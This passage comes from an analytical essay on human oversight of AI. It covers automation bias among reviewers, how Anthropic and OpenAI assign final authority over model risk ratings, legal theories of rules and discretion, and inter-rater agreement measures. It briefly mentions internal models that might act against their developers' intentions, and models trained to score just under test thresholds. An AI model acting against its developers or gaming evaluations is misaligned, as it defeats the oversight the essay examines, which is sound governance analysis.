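The inequality above helps explain why independent information matters. A reviewer who overrides at random changes right and wrong outputs equally often, so *c* equals *b*, and overriding makes the results worse whenever the machine is right more than half the time. To do better, the reviewer needs a way to tell which outputs are wrong. This could be a fact the machine didn't have, such as the caller's story, or a better understanding of the facts they share. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment on language models and found that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. The researchers expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

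For a flagged user, useful information might include a report from someone who knows them, or the user's own explanation. A reviewer who sees only the conversation the classifier has already read can improve on its decision only by understanding the conversation better. That is quite possible with sarcasm or fiction, but less likely with a long technical exchange about chemistry.

The reviewer also needs time to use the information. The EDPS notes that social media moderators often have only seconds to assess an item, and that the Polish advisers had excessive workloads. But extra time doesn't help if the reviewer spends it looking for reassurance. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people searched the internet to check a language model's long answers, and then became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

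Feedback on outcomes should help reviewers learn which of their overrides were mistakes, but many reviewers get little of it. One who bans a harmless user may hear about it on appeal, and one who dismisses a real threat may read about it in the news, but in most cases nobody tells them anything. In airport security, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. An AI company could do the same with invented conversations. The EDPS recommends the method mainly for keeping people alert, and also cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

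The EDPS also suggests that reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. This would measure how far the machine changes their minds, but it may reduce automation bias less than expected. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, every participant answered alone first, yet after talking to the model they raised the probability they gave to its answer from 53 to 81 per cent on average. Judging first probably works best for reviewers who know the subject well enough to form a solid view, because people who are mostly guessing have little reason to defend their answer.

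Hiding the software's judgment from reviewers is also difficult in a review queue. Even if the company hides the score, reviewers know that the software found a file suspicious because it is in the queue. To conceal this, the company would have to mix in conversations that the software had passed as harmless, and its staff would then read more innocent people's private messages.

### From courts and clinics to AI companies

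Reviewers at AI companies usually see only the cases the software flags, so they can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Judges see every defendant, whatever the risk score, and radiologists see every scan, so they can correct both kinds of error.

Improving on the software's false alarms, though, is easier than improving on a judge's risk score. Suppose a mediocre reviewer reads the 108 files from the earlier example and dismisses 80 per cent of the 100 false flags but also, by mistake, 20 per cent of the 8 real ones. The reviewer spares 80 harmless people and misses one or two dangerous ones. This is a great improvement on the software if missing a real threat is nine times as bad as acting against a harmless person, but it does more harm than good if missing one is 99 times as bad.

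The risk may therefore be that reviewers develop the opposite habit to the radiologists'. After dismissing twelve files in a row, a reviewer may expect the thirteenth to be harmless too. The EDPS warns that people lose vigilance when failures are rare, and real threats are rare in this queue.

Experiments on courts and clinics are less informative about model classifications. Most of them test individuals who make many similar decisions, often within minutes. A committee that rates a model has weeks of test results and can ask for more. Its members may still defer to an automated evaluation, but there is little direct evidence on how often they do. The finding that employees favour their company's interests seems more relevant to such a committee than the mammogram results.

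*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that oversight might achieve. A person may take over when the system fails, catch some of its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. Companies that promise human review usually mean that people will catch errors. To check whether review achieves even this, they would also need to count the errors that people introduce.

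Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) raises the more basic objection that people often can't do the oversight policies require, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green argued that government agencies should have evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The child-protection results show that oversight can work, but they also support Green's demand for evidence, since nobody could have known that those teams would succeed without the trial.

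AI companies publish few override rates, so outsiders can't tell how the companies' reviewers compare with judges or doctors. The ICO's *Human review* recommends that organisations log each override and the reasons for it, keep reviewers independent, and give them manageable caseloads. It also suggests mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their involvement is meaningful.

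An override rate alone would not show whether reviewers help, so a company should also report how they did on test cases hidden in the queue. That is feasible for reviews of flagged users, who number in the thousands. But a committee that classifies models decides only a few cases a year, and if it orders strong safeguards and no disaster follows, it can't easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never that dangerous.

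## Who has the last word on a model's risk level

At Anthropic and OpenAI, specialists write up the evidence on how dangerous a model is, colleagues review it, and the chief executive takes part in the final decision or chooses who makes it. The companies differ in who else has to agree, who interprets the rules and who can reverse the decision.

### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The report covers every model the company has released and any internal model that could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, by automating research or by acting against its developers' intentions.

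Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review of one of its risk assessments by Claude, the company's model. The drafters may use their colleagues' criticism to improve the report, but they must also pass it on, so they can't quietly drop an objection.

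The report and the internal criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing and deploying the models. They promptly send their decision, the report and the criticism to the company's Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In an ordinary case, the decision stands without approval from either body.

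The Trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors, and they own no shares in the company.

Besides rating a model, the chief executive and the Officer must judge whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and the report must explain that judgment. Since version 3, Anthropic has presented its most ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone. The chief executive and the Officer may therefore find that a model has crossed a capability threshold and still go ahead without meeting the recommended standard, provided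 the report explains their reasoning.

One exception is that Anthropic has committed to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### When the Board and the Trust must agree

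If an argument about marginal risk plays a "major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can veto the decision. Marginal risk is the risk one developer's model adds, given the risks that other developers' models already pose. For example, if a rival has released a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would add little danger because anyone who wanted such help could already get it.

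This is a sensible place for a veto, because a company in a race can nearly always point to a less careful competitor. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major or minor role. Anthropic's policy doesn't assign that judgment to anyone, so it presumably falls to the Officer, who interprets the policy. The Officer would then be deciding whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval.

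The Board and the Trust could still object afterwards that Anthropic should have asked them, and the report would give them some evidence. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment.

The procedure also covers periodic reports more fully than individual releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis. The Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, but the written steps for internal criticism and for approval by the Board and the Trust mention only Risk Reports. If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The next Risk Report must explain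 how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

The Officer's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, checking major contracts against it and handling reports that colleagues have broken it. Because one person does all this, Anthropic gives staff other people to complain to. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and one possible recipient is an executive who does not work under the Officer. If the complaint is about the Officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board.

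### OpenAI's advisers and its decider

OpenAI's procedure comes from the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, it runs automated tests. For each test, staff choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testing or laboratory studies. It can also clear the model straight away, but the framework lists this option only for models whose results were below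 the chosen scores.

If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The group may then ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend deployment, stronger protections, or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

The recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That one person decides whether to deploy the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its advice.

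Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. If most members thought a model was too dangerous and the chair disagreed, the chair's view would apparently become the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the tests and the recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the summary will mention dissent.

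### Who owns the rating

The framework is less clear about who has the last word on the rating. In one passage, the advisory group can "determine" that a model has crossed a threshold and "therefore recommend" safeguards, which suggests that the group classifies the model and Leadership decides how to respond. But in another, Leadership is responsible for "all final decisions". The group's clearest final authority is over whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework at all.

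The difference matters when a chief executive wants to release a model that the group considers highly dangerous. If the group decides the rating, the chief executive has to accept the remaining risk openly. A chief executive who decides the rating could instead lower it, and the framework would no longer require the extra safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) first raised the possibility of a Critical rating for Astra, and a later OpenAI post confirmed it, but neither post names the person or group that reached the conclusion.

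### OpenAI's overseers

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above Leadership. The committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse decisions or order a different course. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would be independent and that Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.

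A power to reverse a decision is weaker than a requirement to approve it. The directors have to learn of the decision, disagree with it and then act. Until they do, the company can go ahead, and they may act too late to prevent harm.

OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight of serious risks in the EU, where that subsidiary provides OpenAI's most capable models. The document requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail. For more detail on who decides about deployment, it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The added oversight therefore does not change who makes the final decision.

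The advisory group's role may be changing, though. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a report on every covered model before deployment. In November 2026 OpenAI said that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers. The company added that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the group. This wording could mean only that the group doesn't examine every internal step, but it could also mean that the company consults the group less often.

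Who prepares the evidence is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. If the advisory group started receiving weaker evidence, outsiders might not notice, because the formal steps would look the same.

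### Companies that leave the decider unclear

Google DeepMind has been vaguer than either company. Its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, left it to the appropriate governance bodies to approve the company's response to a dangerous model. The framework gave three internal councils as examples, but didn't specify which would decide in a particular case or what would happen if they disagreed. With a procedure like that, outsiders can't tell whether the right people made a decision.

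This problem seems common. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published an assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks. The frameworks often left it unclear who made the final decision and who could veto it. The researchers scored them on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic, and total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

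The researchers graded published documents, so a company could score badly if it kept a good procedure private, or score well and then ignore its own rules. They also looked at whether companies had risk officers and internal audit, which checks whether the rest of the organisation follows its procedures.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a kind of risk officer, but one who helps make the decisions as well as overseeing the process. The company also reviews its own compliance and commissions an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether it made good decisions. For example, a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Officer had received the criticism of a Risk Report without considering whether they were right to reject it.

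### One decider or two

The table compares the two companies' written rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Interpretation of the rules | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model; no general interpreter |
| Changes to the rules | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Leadership decides, on the group's recommendation |
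| Overseers outside management | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Power to stop a decision | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board may reverse any decision |

Anthropic's use of two deciders could prevent mistakes, but only if both have to agree and each decides independently. Suppose each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 4 per cent of the time. If the second person follows the first in half of all cases, the figure rises to 12 per cent.

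A second decider also makes needless delays more likely. If each decider would wrongly block a safe model 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, at least one will block it 19 per cent of the time. A company might reasonably accept these delays for its most dangerous models, since it can release a wrongly blocked model later.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the Officer disagree. If both must approve a release, either can stop it, but if the chief executive prevails in practice, the Officer is only an adviser. OpenAI avoids this uncertainty by giving the decision to one person, which also makes it easier to identify who is responsible for a bad decision.

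### Deciders who interpret the rules

An arbiter who also interprets the rules can change a result without rewriting them. A recent change to Anthropic's policy shows how much can depend on interpretation. One of its thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Staff discussed whether a model would cross it if AI's help only kept progress at its usual rate when it would otherwise have slowed. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not, and revised the threshold accordingly.

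Because this changed the policy, the Board had to approve it and Anthropic had to publish it. If the Officer had reached the same answer by interpreting the existing policy, it would have required neither approval nor publication. The question may soon matter in practice. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company warned in a stock market filing that it might soon reach this threshold, and that it had not always noticed accelerations promptly in the past.

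OpenAI's framework left more for its decision-makers to settle. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, but didn't describe those safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, with Astra's rating still uncertain, it described the update as future work. Two weeks later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Within a few weeks, the company had to decide which safeguards would be adequate and whether its own met that standard.

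The last word also depends on who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and Leadership decides, as with other decisions. A chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore change it unless the board steps in. OpenAI controls changes to the legal framework somewhat more tightly. Its lawyers oversee them, and the company must present important ones to the board committee and the Irish board, and publish its reasons within 30 days.

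For decisions about marginal risk, Anthropic limits the arbiter by requiring more people to agree, while OpenAI sets conditions on the decision itself. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

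OpenAI's conditions are more demanding on paper, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether it made an announcement. But Leadership judges whether the company has met them. Anthropic's rule is less specific about what makes a good argument, but it puts the argument before people outside management. Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone, and they seem compatible.

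### Commercial duties and the power to stop

Both chief executives are responsible for the success of a business that sells access to the models they judge. OpenAI's advisory group consists of company leaders, and Anthropic's policy does not bar the Officer from having other duties or owning shares. In the hiring and lending study described earlier, professionals tended to favour their employers' interests, which is a reason to worry about this arrangement, though they were making much smaller decisions.

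Putting the chief executive in charge has advantages too. A chief executive can order a delay and give a safety team the people and computing power it needs, which an outside committee may struggle to do. A chief executive also has a strong business reason to avoid a disaster. OpenAI delayed Astra and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, so its procedure can lead it to be cautious even at a financial cost. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board pushed for those delays.

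Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, but they don't vote on ordinary decisions. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need their approval. Their power to appoint most of the Board is much greater, but using it would be a slow way to stop a particular release. It is probably more useful as a warning, since a chief executive who often ignored the trustees' advice might eventually face a less friendly Board.

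Overseers also need to know when to object. Anthropic sends its staff's criticism to the Board and the Trust along with each Risk Report. OpenAI's committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the company to send it the advisory group's objections, and directors are unlikely to ask for reports on objections they haven't heard about.

Neither company's rules let the experts who prepare the evidence block a release. The experts can report a breach of the policy, and Anthropic promises staff who do so protection from retaliation. But a chief executive who reads their warnings, follows every required step and still releases the model may not have breached the policy.

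## What written criteria can settle

A chief executive can follow a safety policy exactly and still have much to decide, because no policy settles every case in advance. Legal philosophers were debating how much a text can settle long before AI companies existed. An invented criterion for flagged users can illustrate their ideas: "refer when harm is credible and imminent". It is close to OpenAI's published test for notifying the police.

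### The core and the edge

A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words need a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't use them to communicate. He called the debatable cases around that core the penumbra. In those cases, whoever applies the rule has to make a decision "which is not dictated to him".

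The invented criterion clearly covers a user who writes that they have bought a gun and will shoot a named colleague tonight, and clearly excludes one who asks for a bread recipe. A user who writes in early December that a former boss will "be sorry by Christmas" is a borderline case, and so is one who works out a detailed ambush and says it is for a screenplay.

In the screenplay case, the reviewer has to decide whether "credible" depends on the detail of the plan, the user's history or their access to a weapon. In the case of the former boss, the reviewer must also decide whether three weeks is "imminent". Because the criterion joins these words with "and", both must apply. A reviewer who follows the text in December will therefore not refer a user with a believable plan for an attack in June, which many people would find absurd. It is also unclear whether "harm" includes burning down an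 empty warehouse or a threat to the user's own life, and whether "refer when" means that the reviewer must refer or only that the reviewer may.

Hart denied that logic could settle cases at the edge. If "imminent" means within 48 hours, a threat made on Monday about Saturday is not imminent, but logic doesn't supply the 48 hours. Somebody has to choose that meaning, and Hart thought a sound choice depends on some idea of what the rule ought to be. A reviewer who dismisses the Saturday threat and blames the wording has therefore made a choice without admitting it. (Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that even the core depends on a rule's purpose, as Schauer (2008) recounts.)

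### Weak and strong discretion

A decision may be right or wrong even when the text does not dictate it. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) compared two orders to a sergeant. If a lieutenant tells the sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to judge who they are but can get the answer wrong. Dworkin called this weak discretion. If the lieutenant says to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because no standard binds the choice. People could still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but not for disobeying the order.

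Dworkin noted another weak sense of "discretion", in which nobody can reverse an official's decision. An arbiter has this kind by definition, and it is easy to mistake for strong discretion. A reviewer may make the final decision on whether a threat is credible and still be wrong, just as a football referee can wrongly award a goal that stands.

Reviewers have weak discretion under the rule "refer when harm is credible and imminent". They would have something close to strong discretion if the company told them to refer users "where appropriate". Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also have fairly close to strong discretion when they judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, because two people could weigh the same benefits and risks very differently without either misreading the policy.

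Hart thought that judges have to make a fresh choice when the rules don't clearly settle a case. Dworkin thought that principles still bind them, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, so judges rarely have strong discretion even in hard cases. The dispute affects what a company can fairly tell a reviewer after a bad decision in such a case. If Dworkin is right, the reviewer may have made a mistake, but if Hart is right, the company may only be able to say that it would have chosen differently.

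### The price of precision

The company could avoid some of these arguments with a more exact criterion, such as "refer when the user names a target, a weapon and a date within seven days". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) would call this a rule, because the company decides its content before anyone acts. "Credible and imminent" is closer to a standard, because whoever judges the case decides much of its content afterwards.

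Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, pointed out that rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. The authors of a rule have to study many possible cases in advance. With a standard, they leave that thinking to the people who decide each case, who may repeat it many times. If a rule takes *W* more hours to write than a standard and saves *t* hours per case, it saves time overall once the number of cases exceeds:

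*W* / *t*

If the rule takes 540 more hours to write and saves half an hour per case, the time saved equals the extra writing time after 1,080 cases. Reviewers who read 108 files a day, as in the earlier example, would reach that number in ten days, while a committee that classified five models a year would need more than two centuries. This is one reason to expect precise rules for flagged users and looser standards for dangerous models.

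Reviewers who follow a badly written rule will repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Under the seven-day rule, they would refer an actor who pastes in a scene with a target, a weapon and a date, and ignore a man who plans to attack on the eighth day. But some of the crude results that people blame on rules come from simplicity. Kaplow distinguished when someone works out the content of a rule or standard from how detailed that content is. The company could keep a rule and make it more complicated, for example with an exception for scripts and a longer limit for bombs than for knives. It could also write a complicated standard, with a dozen factors to consider and no weights.

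### Confining, structuring and checking

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in the 1969 book *Discretionary Justice* that officials should lose the discretion they don't need, and that governments should confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, mainly with rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials use their freedom inside those limits, mainly by making them work openly. Checking it means having someone else supervise and review the decisions.

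The company in the example could confine its reviewers by forbidding referrals for drug use or property damage, which would settle part of what "harm" means. It could structure their work by requiring them to record which messages made a threat seem credible and which made it seem imminent. If most of their dismissals were then because the threat did not seem imminent, the company would know to define "imminent" first.

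A second person could check reviewers' decisions by reading every referral and a random sample of dismissals. The dismissals matter because, as Davis put it, "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". Reviewers might excuse threats in fluent English and refer users who made the same threats in broken English. Someone who read only the referrals would see nothing wrong with any of them.

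The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing Davis's *Discretionary Justice*, found many of its proposals reasonable but complained that it had no before-and-after evidence that the proposed controls reduce injustice. He also suspected that rules can create discretion, because an official with many detailed rules has more to choose from. He thought openness was the most important control and perhaps the easiest to subvert, since officials can move the real discussion into private meetings. Davis wanted the best amount of control in each setting, not the most, but Reiss objected that the book never explained how to find it.

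### Measuring agreement

An organisation can start by finding out how far its current criteria determine reviewers' decisions. The usual method is to give several reviewers the same cases and compare their answers. For example, two reviewers could separately decide whether "credible and imminent" applies to each of 1,000 files.

| | Second reviewer refers | Second reviewer declines |
|---|---|---|
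| First reviewer refers | 20 | 20 |
| First reviewer declines | 20 | 940 |

They agree on 960 files, or 96 per cent, which sounds excellent. But each of them declines nearly everything, so they would agree on most files even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which used it to compare people's labels for comments about unrest in Bangladesh, gives the formula:

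κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall referral rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Each reviewer refers 40 of the 1,000 files, or 4 per cent. By chance they would both refer 0.04 × 0.04 of the files, or 0.16 per cent, and both decline 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent. That makes *p*ₑ 0.9232, so:

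κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) ≈ 0.48

The reviewers are therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They disagree most about referrals to the police, where the decision matters most. Of the 60 users whom at least one reviewer would refer, both would refer only 20. When the first reviewer would refer someone, the second would do the same only half the time.

Kappa can also mislead. If the same reviewers agreed on 96 per cent of the files but each referred half of them, kappa would be 0.92. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa may be low when one label dominates, even when the judges usually agree, so it also reports raw agreement. A company would do better still to publish the whole table of four numbers.

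A high kappa wouldn't prove that the criteria produced the agreement, since two people with the same training or prejudices may agree without reading the text. The company could test this by giving half its reviewers, chosen at random, a different wording. If "credible and imminent" and "credible or imminent" led to the same referrals, the reviewers would evidently be relying on something other than the text.

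### How often people agree in practice

People can agree well when labelling harmful content. Two annotators labelled a sample of harmful prompts for *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models. They agreed in 91 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the question, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.89.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) gave annotators a choice more like a reviewer's. For each request or answer, many of which involved images, two people decided whether a system should allow it, add a warning, send it for review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5 per cent of 27,819 decisions, but most of those agreements were to allow. When at least one wanted something stricter, they chose the same action about 68 per cent of the time. That is twice the rate in the invented example, although harmful material was probably much more common in this study than in ordinary traffic.

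Agreement was lower when people applied a real company's policy to ordinary posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Three people labelled each tweet independently, using a codebook based on Twitter's written policy. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.50. It ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, so the same criteria may constrain people's judgements less in some languages than in others.

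The annotators also labelled scams and adult content. They agreed on more than 97 per cent of tweets for both categories, but average kappa across languages was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. Scams were rare, which lowers kappa, but Tonneau and colleagues also found them harder to label consistently. This makes sense because a reader can often recognise pornography from the words alone, but identifying a scam requires judging whether the writer means to deceive.

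Intent is also hard to judge in images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators with backgrounds in AI safety reached an average kappa of 0.74 on one group of harms but 0.63 on malicious image editing, where they sometimes had to infer the purpose of a small change from the edited picture alone. A reviewer applying the word "credible" has to make the same sort of inference, so it is probably harder to apply consistently than "imminent", which at least refers to time.

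Reviewers at AI companies mostly see flagged files, so agreement rates on borderline cases may be the most relevant to them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used classifiers to select prompts with an estimated 35 to 65 per cent chance of being harmful, and had six university students rate them on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, agreement measured by kappa was 0.55. The students agreed most on clear cases and usually differed by only one step. But the two middle steps are on opposite sides of the line between safe and harmful, so a one-step difference there could change the classification.

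Results from students who spend about a minute on each prompt may not apply to trained staff with a full file. Professionals rate the severity of software flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer a set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack needs the victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that both the US National Vulnerability Database and another organisation had scored. The scores conflicted for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61 per cent. Microsoft assessed flaws differently within 75 of 159 groups that had identical descriptions, types and affected products. Zhang and colleagues found that consistency has improved since 2025.

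Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A company that ships software with extra protections switched on can reasonably score a flaw lower than the software's original developers would, because the flaw is less dangerous in its product. In other cases the description lacks a key fact, and the US database's analysts may assume the worst. A scorer with a different default would give a different answer, even if both understood the criteria the same way.

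*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes a survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work. One question concerned malicious code that an attacker plants in a web page, where it runs whenever someone visits. The official guidance counts the visit as an action by the victim, but only 58 per cent of participants answered that way. For every flaw tested, participants split roughly 60 to 40 on whether an attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component.

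Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored some of the same flaws again. Depending on the flaw, about 35 to 55 per cent of them chose a different severity level than before. People who knew the guidance gave the officially correct answers more often, but years of experience with the system made no difference. More than half the participants rated their own knowledge of the guidance as basic or none.

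### Noise audits

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They recommend that organisations measure it with a noise audit, in which many employees independently judge the same realistic cases. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same customer to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent.

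An audit can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If one underwriter quotes £9,500 and another quotes £16,700 for the same policy, at least one of them must be wrong. This makes audits useful for referrals and model classifications, where the right answer may never be known. But an audit can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all of a company's reviewers took crime fiction too seriously and reported novelists, the audit would miss the error because the reviewers agreed with one another.

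The book distinguishes several sources of noise, which call for different remedies. Some people are stricter than others overall (level noise). People may also be equally strict on average but differ about particular cases (pattern noise), and the same person may decide differently on another day (occasion noise), as the CVSS scorers did. The two reviewers in the table each refer 40 users, so there is no level noise between them. They need a shared understanding of "credible", because telling them both to be stricter or more lenient would not fix their disagreement.

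If ten reviewers each spent 20 minutes on the same 50 files, an audit would take about 167 hours of reviewer time. The company should include both easy and hard files and report the results for each separately, because it could raise or lower the overall agreement by changing the mix. It should also mix the files into the normal queue, since reviewers who know they are being audited may read more carefully than usual.

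A committee that rates models is harder to audit because there is only one and it has few cases. Its members could still write down their ratings before discussing a model, which would show how much they disagreed before reaching a consensus. The company could also give the evidence on an old model to a second group that didn't know the original result, though this may be impossible for a famous model.

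### Tight rules or loose ones

If an audit finds a lot of noise, the obvious remedy is a tighter rule. Users and engineers can predict how such a rule will be applied, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. A tight rule is probably most valuable when someone badly wants a particular answer. A chief executive eager to release a model can come to believe that the help it gives attackers is not "significant", but will find it harder to explain away a test score above a limit the company published a year earlier.

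People can also manipulate detailed criteria. One CVSS scorer in the 2023 survey admitted arbitrarily answering that an attacker would need physical access, because this brought the total down to "low". Another called the system a "veneer of objectivity". Under a loose standard, the first scorer could have just called the flaw minor. The detailed questions made the scorer's opinion look like a measurement, but they also produced a specific false answer that a colleague could challenge.

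The case for loose criteria is strongest when the risks are new. The seven-day rule would miss a user who sets an AI agent to harass a former partner for months, because the harassment involves no weapon and no date. Tight rules are also easier to game. A user who knows about the seven-day limit can leave out the date, and a company that knows which test the rule relies on can train its model to score just under the threshold. Keeping the rule secret makes gaming harder, but then outsiders can't check whether the company follows it.

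On balance, fairly tight rules suit decisions about flagged users, because cases are common enough to justify the work of writing rules and the company can revise them after each audit. Model classification is more difficult. Its cases are few and unfamiliar, which favours a standard, but it also faces the most commercial pressure, and that is a reason to use a rule.

One compromise is a rule that requires caution in some cases but never prevents reviewers from being cautious in others. OpenAI's preset test scores work in a similar way, since a low score allows the advisory group to clear a model immediately but doesn't require it to. A company could likewise require reviewers to refer a file to a senior colleague whenever it contains a target, a weapon and a date, and leave them free to refer any other file that worries them. If a user left out the date, the reviewer could still refer the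 file. The actor's script would go to the senior colleague, which would take time and intrude on the actor's privacy, but it wouldn't automatically go to the police. The senior colleague would still have to decide, without help from the rule, whether the threat was credible.

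## What a shared purpose can settle

The senior colleague could ask what the rule is for. In *Positivism and fidelity to law* (1958), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued against Hart that people interpret a law by looking for the aim of the whole provision, and that they can't do it just by checking what each word normally covers.

Fuller imagined that some residents want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others think it would be an eyesore and object that the park bans vehicles. The truck still runs, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, and Hart's theory would seem to place it in the core of the rule. But it is hard to say whether the ban covers the memorial without knowing its purpose. A truck that never moves is no problem if the ban is meant to protect children from traffic, but the objectors have a case if it is meant to keep machinery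 out of a quiet green place.

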